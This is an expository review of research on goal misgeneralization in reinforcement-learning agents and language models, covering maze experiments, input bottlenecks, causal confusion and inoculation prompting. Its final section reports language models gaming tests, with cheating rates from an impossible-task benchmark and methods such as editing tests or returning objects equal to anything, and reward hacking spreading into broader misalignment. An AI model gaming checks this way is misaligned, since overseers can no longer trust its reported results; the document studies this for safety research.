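If the agent in the second row has to choose between a red ring and a blue ring, it should reach the red one first in about 69% of the runs in which it reaches either. It last earned reward from a blue object, but the second stage did not lower its value for red. If the second goal had been a blue ring, the two goals would have shared no feature, and the agent would have ended with values of 4 for each shape and 1 for each colour, whichever goal came first. The method therefore reproduces the order effects, as well as their absence when the goals share no feature.

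This closely resembles blocking in animals, although blue is only partly blocked here because the cross alone supplies 4 of the required 5. Brown and Young also saw signs of this in their training curves. An agent's performance usually dropped when its goal changed, but sometimes it didn't, because the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued. Such an agent has little reason to learn anything else about the object.

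The example also gives the stronger signal the same four-fifths share as the simple credit rule does. That rule did not specify the signal strengths, but Brown and Young estimated them from behaviour. Their program simulated the training histories, compared the predicted choices with the real ones, and adjusted 57 numbers to reduce the error. These were the 55 entries of S that they allowed to vary, τ, and a common starting value for **w**.

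In the fitted model, a feature's strength is its diagonal entry in SSᵀ, which corresponds to the squares of 2 and 1 in the example. Cross was strongest at 8.9, followed by ring and plus at 6.1 each, blue at 4.8, red at 4.5 and diamond at 3.5. Black scored 1.6. If the weights start at zero, these estimates imply that training on a red cross gives about two thirds of the value to the cross, while training on a red diamond gives about 56% to red. Both results agree with the preferences of the two agents described above.

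### How good the forecasts were

Brown and Young compared their method with several variants, some of them simpler. They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones. For the "all agents" column of the table, they fitted and tested each version on the same data. For the other columns, they fitted it to data from one kind of training and tested it on data from another.

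| Version | All agents | Fitted to one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed method | 0.151 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Adds pairs of features, no confusion | 0.161 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| No feature confusion | 0.177 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

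The version that uses only the last stage refines the crude rule that an agent will pursue whatever last earned it reward. The full method was more accurate, identifying the more popular object in 87.7% of pairs, excluding near-ties, compared with 77.3% for the last-stage version. Excluding runs in which the agent reached neither object lowered the figures to 79.0% and 71.7%.

When Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training histories, the error barely changed, rising from 0.151 to 0.153. Predicting the results of unseen kinds of training is a harder test. One such kind adds a distractor, which can separate features that otherwise coincide. If the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red ring, the simulated agent gains value for crosses, loses value for rings and learns less about red. The method predicted these effects well even when Brown and Young had fitted it only to agents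 trained without distractors.

Ignoring the order of the stages made little difference. In the worked example, training on both crosses at once would give 4.44 to cross and 0.56 to each colour. This differs from the result of training in sequence mainly in tests that compare red with blue, and most of the 276 pairs test something else. Only 40 of the 96 two-stage histories without distractors involve goals that share exactly one feature, and order has no strong effect in most of the others. Ignoring order mattered more when the researchers fitted the method to one-stage agents and tested it on two-stage agents, raising the error from 0.185 to 0.202. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for a small part of the variation, and that their method may not capture them fully.

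The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. An agent might, for instance, value red crosses more than its separate values for red and crosses imply. To test the assumption, the researchers fitted values directly to each agent's observed choices, which gives the lowest error that any forecast of a given type could achieve. That error was 0.125 when feature values were summed and 0.092 when every object could have its own value. The summing assumption therefore accounts for more than half of the method's error above 0.092, although the more flexible fit also had more than twice as many adjustable numbers.

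These results are the best evidence so far that someone can forecast a learned goal, but they come from one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. Each training history was also run with only one random seed. If chance had often reversed the agents' preferences, a forecast based on training history alone could hardly have been so accurate. But the 96 two-stage agents without distractors began as copies of 12 agents, so their results are not independent. An unusual preference in one of the 12 could have passed to its eight copies.

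The main limitation for a designer choosing an agent's inputs is that S comes from behaviour. Brown and Young had to train and test many agents to estimate it, and they always used the same image format. Their method does not show how S would change if the images were smaller or encoded colour differently, and S has no entry for a feature that never appeared in the data.

### Shape or colour

Brown and Young connect the strong influence of shape in their results to earlier findings about convolutional networks, the type they used. For example, Feinman and Lake (2018) found in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* that simple networks develop a bias towards shape after seeing as few as three examples of each of four kinds of object. This suggests that networks can learn the bias quickly from experience, so it need not be built in.

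Other experiments found the opposite preference. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of network, including a convolutional one, to sort pictures into three classes. Each class had its own colour, shape, size and orientation, so any one of these features was enough to sort the training pictures perfectly. When the researchers tested the networks on pictures whose features indicated different classes, all three kinds sorted almost entirely by colour. Repeating the training with ten different sets of starting weights hardly changed the order of preference.

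In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) also found that training favoured colour over shape. They trained two convolutional networks on pictures in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well, then tested how accurately a simple linear classifier could read each feature from each network's internal activity. The classifier could read colour almost perfectly, but shape much less accurately. In some layers of one network, shape was harder to read than before training.

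A closer look at the maze experiments resolves part of the conflict. The preference for yellow in the earlier mazes came largely from the colour channel through which an agent detected its target, so it was weak evidence for a general preference for colour over shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents preferred both red and blue to the diamond, so they did not always favour shape either. Crosses, rings and plus signs were easy for Brown and Young's network to learn, but diamonds were harder.

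The tasks also differ, because a network that sorts pictures by colour has to tell red from blue, while an agent with a single red goal only has to tell it from the walls, the floor and the grey circle that represents the agent. The agent may therefore learn little about red in particular. This might explain why shape did better in Brown and Young's mazes, but the yellow-line agents also had a single goal, so it can't explain all the differences between the maze experiments. To find the cause, researchers would have to train one network on the same objects in both kinds of task and vary the resolution and background separately.

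A broader comparison also provides evidence against a universal ranking. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of feature at a time and measured how much accuracy networks lost. Networks trained on everyday photographs relied most on shape, those trained on medical images on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images on texture. One standard network kept only 28% of its original accuracy when the small-scale shapes in photographs were scrambled, but 80% when texture was smoothed away. With a newer training recipe, the same design kept 62% when small-scale shapes were scrambled.

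Burgert and colleagues also warn that the feature a network follows when two features conflict may not be the one it relies on most in ordinary images. Similarly, a maze agent that picks a blue cross over a red ring may still use redness to find red crosses.

### What makes a feature easy to learn

Researchers who study image classifiers call a feature's ease of learning its availability, which is close to what "salience" means here. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished availability from predictivity, the proportion of training examples in which the feature indicates the right label. They generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right no more often. They then amplified the shortcut's signal, which made it more available without changing its predictivity.

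When both features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied mostly on this shortcut even when it was the worse predictor. The researchers compared the networks' reliance on the shortcut with that of the best possible classifier, because using it a little can be sensible when both features carry useful information. The bias grew with the number of layers in the network.

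Networks whose units only add and scale their inputs showed relatively little bias. This fits the simple credit rule, which corrects itself when training separates two signals. Adding a single layer of nonlinear units, which practical deep networks depend on, produced a clear bias. Designers therefore can't assume that a few examples separating a proxy from the intended feature will correct a deep network.

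The same effect appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square, each with a colour that indicated the label, and changed only their relative sizes. A standard convolutional network relied more on the larger shape. When they made the circle four times as available as the square, the network relied more on the circle even though it predicted the label less accurately. A designer could therefore influence which feature a network uses without removing either, because cropping, zooming and shrinking change how many pixels a feature occupies. However, these networks only classified images and did not pursue goals.

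Availability also depends on the network. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared transformers with simpler networks on an artificial task. Each label depended on whether certain hidden positions in a string contained an odd or even number of ones, and longer strings made the rule harder to learn. The transformers coped better than the simpler networks with unreliable labels but worse with harder rules. They were also about 35 times larger and used different training settings, so architecture may not explain all of the difference. Paren also notes that researchers have no agreed definition of a "simple" feature.

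The order of learning can also affect a network's internal activity. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report an easy feature and a hard one. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in their internal activity. Training on the hard feature first reduced this gap but did not eliminate it. This parallels the persistence of early values in the maze agents, but a feature can account for more of a network's activity without having more influence on its choices.

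Brown and Young acknowledge that longer training might weaken the effects of salience and early values. In the maze where cheese normally lay on a dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that extending standard training from 200 million to 1.5 billion steps reduced goal misgeneralization only slightly. In Brown and Young's mazes without distractors, colour and shape always coincided within a stage, so further training would have given the agents no new evidence about which one mattered.

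### Estimating salience before training

A forecast would be more useful if designers could estimate salience without first training hundreds of agents. Hermann and Lampinen found that in untrained networks, colour was the easiest feature to read from the internal activity, followed by shape and then texture. When two of these features predicted the label equally well, the trained networks favoured them in the same order. A designer could measure how easily each feature can be read from an untrained agent's activity with each proposed image format, though a match for three features in two networks is limited evidence that this would work.

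The neural tangent kernel, which measures how a small training step on one input changes a network's output for another, might also help predict an agent's preferences. In Brown and Young's simplified model, the matrix SSᵀ similarly determines how training on one goal object changes the value of others. Researchers could calculate the kernel of an untrained maze agent for two image formats, use it to predict which features would be stronger in each, and compare the predictions with matrices fitted to trained agents.

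Work on classifiers suggests that an agent's preferences would be difficult to predict from its training history. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to measure a feature's availability, meaning how easy it is to learn. It finds that this measure rises as the feature becomes more correlated with the correct label, so the measure doesn't separate availability from how well the feature predicts the label. In a set of bird photographs with more than one shortcut, the measure also failed to detect a shortcut that the network learned later than another.

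## Experiments that narrow or remove an agent's inputs

Designers who can't predict which feature an agent will pursue could still withhold the features they don't want it to use. This might remove a proxy, make the agent rely more heavily on a proxy, or change only how skilful the agent is. Most such experiments record only scores, which rarely show which of these happened.

### The car that sees its own brake light

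Imitation learning trains a program to copy an expert. In its simplest form, a network receives the expert's observations and learns to predict the expert's action at each moment, without any reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates how this can fail with a hypothetical car. One model receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. Another receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well in recordings, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

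Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes on ten occasions, and the light lags one frame behind the pedal. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong only at the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it, so it predicts the driver's action correctly in 980 frames. But when the model takes over, the light is off, so the model doesn't brake and the light never comes on.

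This mistake is called causal confusion. In the recordings, the driver's earlier actions affect both the light and what the driver does next, so the light predicts braking without causing it. When the model drives, its own actions control the light, and the correlation no longer helps. Covering the dashboard forces the model to use the road, which the driver was responding to.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari video games. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations, but one network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which appeared as a number on the screen in the Atari games. The networks with this extra information either needed many more demonstrations to earn as much reward as the others or never earned as much. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions in unseen recordings better but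 played worse.

The paper also reproduces results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained models to drive in the game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's past positions as input.

| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
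| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision figures varied a lot, but all three driving measures favoured the models with less information.

In these experiments, removing an input improved competence by eliminating a misleading cue. They provide little evidence about goals, because the agents used the brake light and the previous action as proxies for the expert's reasons for acting, not for a reward to pursue.

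Agents that learn from reward can have a similar problem. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, describes policy confounding, in which an agent's own habits create correlations between its observations and its rewards. These correlations can fail when the agent leaves its usual routes. Suau reduced the problem by changing the learning rule rather than the inputs. Training used the advantage function, which rates an action by how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour in the same situation.

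### Finding the misleading input

Covering the dashboard works only if someone suspects the light. De Haan and colleagues devised a way to find the misleading input by experiment. If an observation consists of *n* separate variables, any subset of them could be the true causes of the expert's actions, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities. The researchers trained one network to handle all of them:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G).

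Here X is the observation and G is a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which variables to keep. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so a zero in the mask deletes a variable. The network f also receives the mask, so it can distinguish a deleted variable from one whose value is zero. Training uses a new random mask each time, and the trained network behaves like a different policy for each mask.

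The researchers then ran the network with one mask for a whole episode, recorded the return, and repeated this with other masks. They used linear regression to estimate how much each variable raised the return, and increasingly chose masks that kept the helpful variables. At the end, they selected the most probable mask. In another version, they asked the expert what to do in situations where the policies produced by different masks disagreed most.

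In both control tasks, running the policies identified the true causes within tens of episodes. A rival method needed about 1,500 episodes to match that result in one of the tasks. In Pong and another Atari game, the selected policies did as well as comparable policies that had never seen the printed number. Policies trained with random masks but then given every input did worse, so the benefit came largely from choosing the right inputs to remove.

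The method also needs information that the recordings lack, either rewards or further answers from the expert. Test episodes can't show which of two inputs to drop if both lead to equally good results. The variables must also be separate. When the researchers blended the variables of one control task, the average reward fell from −137 to −145 with test episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert answers. For the Atari games, they first had to train another network to split each picture into 30 or 50 numbers. Asking the expert did not work for these games.

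Causal confusion remains a problem in robotics. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each form of it has needed its own fix or repeated questions to an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another. For example, a driving model that receives the car's speed can learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and covering the brake light would not prevent this. The paper also describes a case where copying an input solves the imitation task exactly, so more data cannot remove the shortcut.

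### Training an information bottleneck

A designer who doesn't know which inputs to delete can limit how much information gets through and let training decide what to keep. Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a noisy encoder. For each observation *s*, the encoder calculates the mean and spread of a bell curve and draws the internal signal *z* at random from it. The rest of the network sees only *z*. Training maximizes

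E[R] − β E[D_KL(p(z | s) ‖ q(z))],

where R is the return and q is a fixed bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's curve for an observation departs from the fixed one. Its average is never less than the mutual information between *z* and *s*, so the penalty limits the number of bits that pass. A larger β makes this bottleneck tighter, whereas in the formula of Tishby and colleagues a larger β lets more detail through.

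For example, let *z* be a single number with a standard deviation of 1. If the encoder gives every observation a mean of 0, the penalty is zero, but the signal carries no information about the observation. If it gives some observations a mean of +1 and others −1, the penalty is 0.72 bits per observation. Means of +2 and −2 are easier to tell apart despite the noise, but the penalty rises to 2.9 bits. Training therefore favours a distinction only if it adds enough reward to outweigh the penalty.

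A heavy penalty at the start can stop an agent from learning anything useful. Lu and colleagues therefore began without one and raised β gradually, so that the agent would first learn the task and then discard the details it didn't need.

The experiments tested the agents in settings with different dynamics, or rules for how actions change the world. In one task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, earning 1 point per step up to a maximum of 200. Training used push forces from 7 to 13 and pole lengths from 0.45 to 0.55. An ordinary agent failed with unfamiliar pole lengths, while the agent with a bottleneck could handle almost all forces from 1 to 40 and lengths from 0.1 to 1.7. It also scored more than 195 with forces of 80 and 160 and poles up to 6.8 long.

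As the penalty strength β rose, the cart agent at first succeeded in more of 20 unfamiliar settings. Its success then dropped sharply as the encoder lost information the agent needed.

The gains were smaller for more complicated bodies. The researchers trained a simulated humanoid with its mass and joint damping scaled by 0.8 to 1.25, then tested it at scales from 0.5 to 1.55. With a well-chosen β, its average reward in unfamiliar settings was about 30% higher than without a bottleneck. A simulated two-legged cheetah trained at body densities from 750 to 1,000 also did better with a bottleneck in most tests at densities from 50 to 2,000. Its performance still fell outside the training range, with or without the bottleneck.

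The researchers trained agents on three maze layouts and then retrained them on a fourth. Agents with a tight bottleneck reached near-optimal reward about twice as fast as those without one. A very loose bottleneck made almost no difference.

### Better generalization, possibly towards the wrong goal

These results concern competence. Changing a pole's length doesn't separate the intended goal from a proxy, because keeping the pole upright earns the reward at every length. The cheetah and the humanoid likewise earn reward for moving forward, whatever their weight. An agent with a proxy goal could improve in the same way if pursuing the proxy still earned reward in the new settings.

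In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) obtained record results in CoinRun by combining a bottleneck with carefully placed noise. But the coin in the standard game is always at the end of the level, so the agent may have scored higher only because it got better at running right. In that case, the bottleneck would have made it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

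The training formula shows why a bottleneck may leave a proxy in place. In the example of red crosses and blue rings, colour and shape always coincide in training. Suppose the encoder sets the mean of *z* to a weighted sum of a colour signal and a shape signal, where each signal is +1 or −1 and the weights sum to 1.

| Weight on colour | Weight on shape | Red cross | Blue ring | Red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
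| 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

As with the one-bit codes, all three encoders send the same signals in training, so they earn the same reward and incur the same penalty at every β. Tightening the bottleneck therefore can't favour shape over colour.

A bottleneck can also preserve a misleading feature because the feature predicts well. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) gives the example of a drug trial in which healthier patients choose to take the drug. A code trained to predict recovery will keep information about patients' health, even if the drug does nothing. The paper describes a modified bottleneck that counts only how much the outcome changes when someone forces the code to change. Like de Haan and colleagues' method, this requires knowledge about interventions, not only observed correlations.

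Robotics researchers have a formal standard for ignoring a shortcut. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) writes it as

P(a | u, v) = P(a | u),

where *a* is the action, *u* is the feature that should determine it, such as an object's shape and position, and *v* is the shortcut, such as the background. Once *u* is known, changing *v* should not affect the action. Nothing in the bottleneck's objective requires this. *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026), which builds a similar bottleneck into a robot's controller, describes it as "more of a regularizer than an invariance guarantee". A regularizer discourages a network from fitting accidental details of its training data, but a proxy that always earns reward isn't accidental in that sense.

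### Removing the opponent from Pong

A concept bottleneck restricts an agent to information labelled in terms people can understand. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built such agents for nine Atari games. The first stage lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and colour. The next calculates relations between objects, such as distance. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions. A designer can delete any object, property or relation before training.

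In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball past the other. The decision tree of one successful agent compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues then noticed that the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay, and that their heights had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the paddle the more reliable signal. If so, the flicker was an accidental input filter that favoured a proxy, but the researchers did not test this by training agents with a steady ball.

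The researchers next made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play. Ordinary deep networks, which learned from the game's pictures, failed in the same way. Before this test, maps showing which parts of the picture mattered to those networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made their behaviour look sensible.

When the researchers deleted the opponent from the inputs and trained new agents, those agents could play whether or not the opponent was visible. The researchers also deleted some other inputs, including colours, but an agent that never receives the opponent's position can't depend on seeing it. The new agents averaged 17.5 points in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 for agents that received the opponent's position. Each average comes from three training runs, and the difference is well within the variation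 between runs. The ordinary score therefore did not show which agents depended on seeing the opponent.

This is strong evidence that removing an input can remove an agent's reliance on a proxy, but weaker evidence that it changes the agent's goal. Agents with a misgeneralized goal should pursue it competently, but these agents played at random level once the opponent disappeared. Their goal may always have been to return the ball, and they may have used the opponent's paddle to locate it. Delfosse and colleagues also tested a version in which the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. An agent whose goal was to match the opponent should line up with the stationary paddle, but the researchers measured scores, not where the agent's paddle went.

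They also found that changing the reward could help. When they gave a Pong agent extra reward for staying level with the ball, it did not rely on the opponent. In another game, Kangaroo, the reward was the problem. The player is a mother kangaroo who is meant to climb to her captive child, but punching monkeys on the way earns more points. Agents learned to stay at the bottom and punch. Removing an input can't fix this kind of problem, because it doesn't make the intended goal earn more than the alternative. The researchers added reward for progress towards the child, and the agents then completed the level.

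The Pong correction also depended on favourable conditions. The software read the objects' positions almost perfectly from the game's memory, and the researchers knew which concepts to offer. Random detection errors noticeably harmed learning only in Kangaroo. But the method had no concepts for describing a maze, so it could not yet handle games such as Ms. Pac-Man properly.

### A policy that ignores its goal

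When people can read an agent's policy, they can find a mistake in it before anyone changes the environment. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, trained a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning. Other methods train a neural network first and then build a tree that imitates it, but the tree may behave differently from the network. In Marton's control tasks, reward dropped by 2.5 to 3.4 standard deviations from the network to the imitation tree, for two sizes of tree. Marton's method showed essentially no drop, because people read the same tree that was trained.

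In a small grid world, an agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal in the top right corner. The goal and the lava stayed in the same places throughout training. The decision tree solved the task consistently by checking whether the square to the agent's left was empty and whether there was lava ahead. The agent had learned to follow the wall without stepping into lava. It did not use the goal's position, although the goal was part of its observations.

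Marton then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck, as one would expect from reading the tree. Neural networks behaved the same way, so the tree's limited size can't be the whole reason for the failure. An agent that gets stuck may have lost competence rather than learned a different goal, though following a wall is a recognizable proxy for reaching the corner.

Marton fixed the problem by retraining the agent with the goal and lava in random places, not by narrowing its inputs. The new tree checked for the goal and moved towards it. The original agent had already filtered out the intended feature because training never required it, so a tighter limit on information would not have encouraged the agent to restore it.

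### Attention in agents that plan

Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a bottleneck modelled on the way people attend to a few things while they plan. The agent represents a grid world as a set of objects, one per square. Before it acts, it predicts the result of each action it is considering. An attention layer selects a small number *k* of objects for that action, and the agent predicts changes only to those. It then copies the changes back into its representation of the whole grid. For instance, when it considers stepping forward, it should attend to the square in front, which may contain lava.

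Zhao trained the agents on 8-by-8 grids, with a new layout in every run. The agents started at the left or right edge and had to reach a goal on the opposite edge. In the tests, they had to cross from top to bottom or bottom to top, at several levels of difficulty. Each result came from 20 training runs.

Agents with and without the bottleneck did equally well on layouts like those in training, but those with it succeeded more often in the rotated tests. Zhao compared limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 objects and found that 4 and 8 worked best, though every limit was better than none. The advantage tended to grow in larger grids, where there was more to ignore.

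The goal's place along the edge varied, so an agent that had memorized a location would have done badly. This makes the success rate better evidence about goals than a score in a world where nothing moves. But Zhao did not offer agents a choice between the intended goal and a proxy. The bottleneck also applied only to the part of the agent that predicted the effects of actions. A separate part, which estimated the value of each situation, still received all the objects. If that part had learned to value a proxy, better predictions would have helped the agent reach the proxy.

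### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary the strength of a bottleneck and then test which of two coinciding targets an agent pursues. Lu and colleagues varied the strength but measured reward. Zhao varied the number of attended objects but measured success on new layouts. Delfosse and colleagues tested for reliance on a proxy, but they did so by removing an object they had identified, not by varying a general limit on information.

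The simplified mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek would suit such an experiment, because each agent takes only about 40 minutes to train. Researchers could train 100 agents at each of five bottleneck strengths in about 333 hours of training time. They would keep the images and rewards the same, then offer each agent the trained colour in a new shape and the trained shape in a new colour. They would also need to measure how efficiently agents reach single objects. Otherwise, they could mistake clumsiness caused by a tight bottleneck for a weakened preference.

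### When narrowing helps

Narrowing an agent's inputs reliably removes a proxy when someone knows which input carries it and can also remove every other input that reveals the same information. In Pong, deleting one object was enough. In driving, the previous action is harder to hide because the car's speed and past positions also reveal it.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) notes that removing inputs that encourage shortcuts can help robots generalize, but other tasks may later need the discarded information. It describes a compromise in the robot controller AC-VLA, which drops the wrist camera's image only while the gripper is closed. This is a form of gating, and its designers had to know when the image was likely to mislead the controller.

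If nobody knows which input is the proxy, training must sometimes separate it from the intended goal. How often the two must separate seems to depend on the task. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained language models with a cue in the prompt that often coincided with tasks requiring a search tool. When cue and task matched in at least 80% of examples, the models later made needless searches on maths problems that contained the cue. At 70% or below, these searches largely disappeared. In CoinRun, by contrast, moving the coin in 2% of levels had a clear effect.

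A different training objective can give more weight to rare levels where the intended goal and its proxy differ. An agent's regret is the gap between its return and the best possible return in the same level. In the cheese maze, an agent that always goes to the corner has low average regret if the cheese is rarely elsewhere, but its worst regret is still high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training which comes close enough to minimizing the worst expected regret can't produce this kind of misgeneralization, though current methods don't always get that close. The designer's set of possible levels must also include one with the cheese outside the corner, because otherwise an agent that seeks the corner has no regret.

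## Language models: what the model and its grader are shown

When a language model writes code, passing the tests usually coincides with doing what the user asked, much as reaching the corner coincided with reaching the cheese. Which of these goals the model learns could depend on what it can read, including its instructions and sometimes the tests. It could also depend on what the grader can see. The grader may be a person, a test program or another model, and it rarely sees everything the model did.

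### Visible and hidden tests

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took short programming problems from LiveCodeBench and bugs in real software projects from SWE-bench. They had a language model alter the tests for these tasks to contradict the written instructions. If the correct answer was 2, the altered tests might require 3, or both 2 and 3. The researchers told the models being tested to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by cheating.

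The table gives the cheating rates of two OpenAI models when the tests contradicted each other.

| Tasks and condition | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems, loose prompt | 92% | over 85% |
| Short problems, strict prompt | 1% | 33% |
| Real software, strict prompt | 54% | 49% |
| Real software, strict prompt and a way to quit | 9% | 12% |

The strict prompt told models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. Models given a way to quit could use a phrase that ended the task and called for a human. This option helped much less with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

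Hiding the tests in the real software tasks cut successful cheating to near zero, but it also made models worse at the ordinary versions. Letting models read the tests without changing them restored their ordinary performance. Read-only access worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests. Models could still cheat by writing code that recognized a particular test, or by creating an object that counted as equal to anything.

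These rates measure behaviour in a setting, not a goal that the setting produced. The researchers did no training, so GPT-5 had the same learned goals whether it cheated 92% of the time or 1%. The prompt selected among behaviours the model had already learned, as hunger and thirst did in the mice that knew both tones. The near-zero rate with hidden tests is hard to interpret, because a model that can't see a test has little chance of tailoring code to it, whatever its goals. To find out whether visible tests affect which goal a model learns, researchers would have to train some copies with visible tests and others without, and test them all under the same conditions.

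More recent models still cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of evaluations of Anthropic's models, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time on impossible coding problems, and 20.0% of the time when prompted not to. Claude Opus 4.6's rates were 45.0% and 37.5%.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Other researchers have changed what a model reads during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. They trained on example responses, which can teach unwanted behaviour along with the behaviour the designer wants. In October 2025, two teams published a remedy called inoculation prompting. They added a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, kept the example responses the same, and removed the request when they tested the model.

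In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompts included an instruction to use capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

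In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using only examples in which reviews that mentioned ambience scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. In the test reviews, this pattern was reversed. An ordinary fine-tuned model did badly because it relied on ambience as a proxy for a high score. Telling the model during training that reviews mentioning ambience score higher recovered most of the lost accuracy, averaged over at least ten training runs. Sentences about food or shoe size, used in place of the one about ambience, worked much less well.

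In another of their experiments, every training example was a program that returned the answer to the one visible test instead of solving the problem. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model still solved more problems correctly after training than before.

These experiments come close to testing whether filters influence which goal a model learns. They changed only the input and kept the responses the same, and the learned behaviour changed. However, the prompts added information instead of removing it, and the models learned by copying examples rather than from rewards. Most of the experiments also measured a habit, such as speaking Spanish, rather than a goal.

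### Why it might work

Tan and colleagues suggest that the added instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. Suppose a model normally answers in Spanish 1% of the time. A Spanish answer then carries 6.6 bits of information. If the instruction raises the chance to 95%, the answer carries only 0.07 bits, and the model has little left to learn from it about answering in Spanish.

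*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) states this idea formally. Let π₀(y | x, C) be the probability that the untrained model gives response y to request x under prompt C. The inoculation prompt C_s raises the log probability of a response, compared with a neutral prompt C₀, by

A(x, y) = log π₀(y | x, C_s) − log π₀(y | x, C₀).

If training under the neutral prompt acts like a reward r(x, y), training on the same responses under the inoculation prompt acts like a reward r(x, y) − βA(x, y), where β is a scale factor. The inoculation prompt therefore reduces the reward most for responses that it makes much more likely. This resembles blocking, with the prompt as the established predictor.

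The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In four of five cases, Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which elicited more of the unwanted behaviour from the untrained model also inoculated better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth case, none of the prompts made the untrained model cheat, yet they still reduced cheating after training. Tan and colleagues taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than a direct instruction to use capitals.

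Part of the effect may come from using any fixed prompt in training. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports that a model can learn to show a trait only when that prompt is present, and that varying the prompt's wording reduces this. Using a fixed prompt can't explain the whole effect, because Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated prompts worked much less well than relevant ones.

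### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

The first experiments used example responses, but later ones used rewards. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated almost every time when their prompts pointed out a loophole, but almost never after the researchers removed that text.

A study that Anthropic published in November 2025 compared training prompts that permitted reward hacking with ones that forbade it. According to *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, permitting the hacking kept it from spreading into other kinds of misbehaviour. Forbidding it delayed the hacking, but the model became more broadly misaligned once it learned to hack. The post's own attempt to reproduce that harmful effect, by fine-tuning on examples, failed.

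*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic's risk reports describe using inoculation to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It also cites evidence that the method only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

Even irrelevant inputs may affect what a model learns. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a change to training conversations designed to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic kept the requests the same but added tools that were no help with them and made the system prompts, which set up each conversation, more varied. Training on these conversations substantially reduced harmful behaviour when the model later worked as an agent. Because the tools and the prompts changed together, the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

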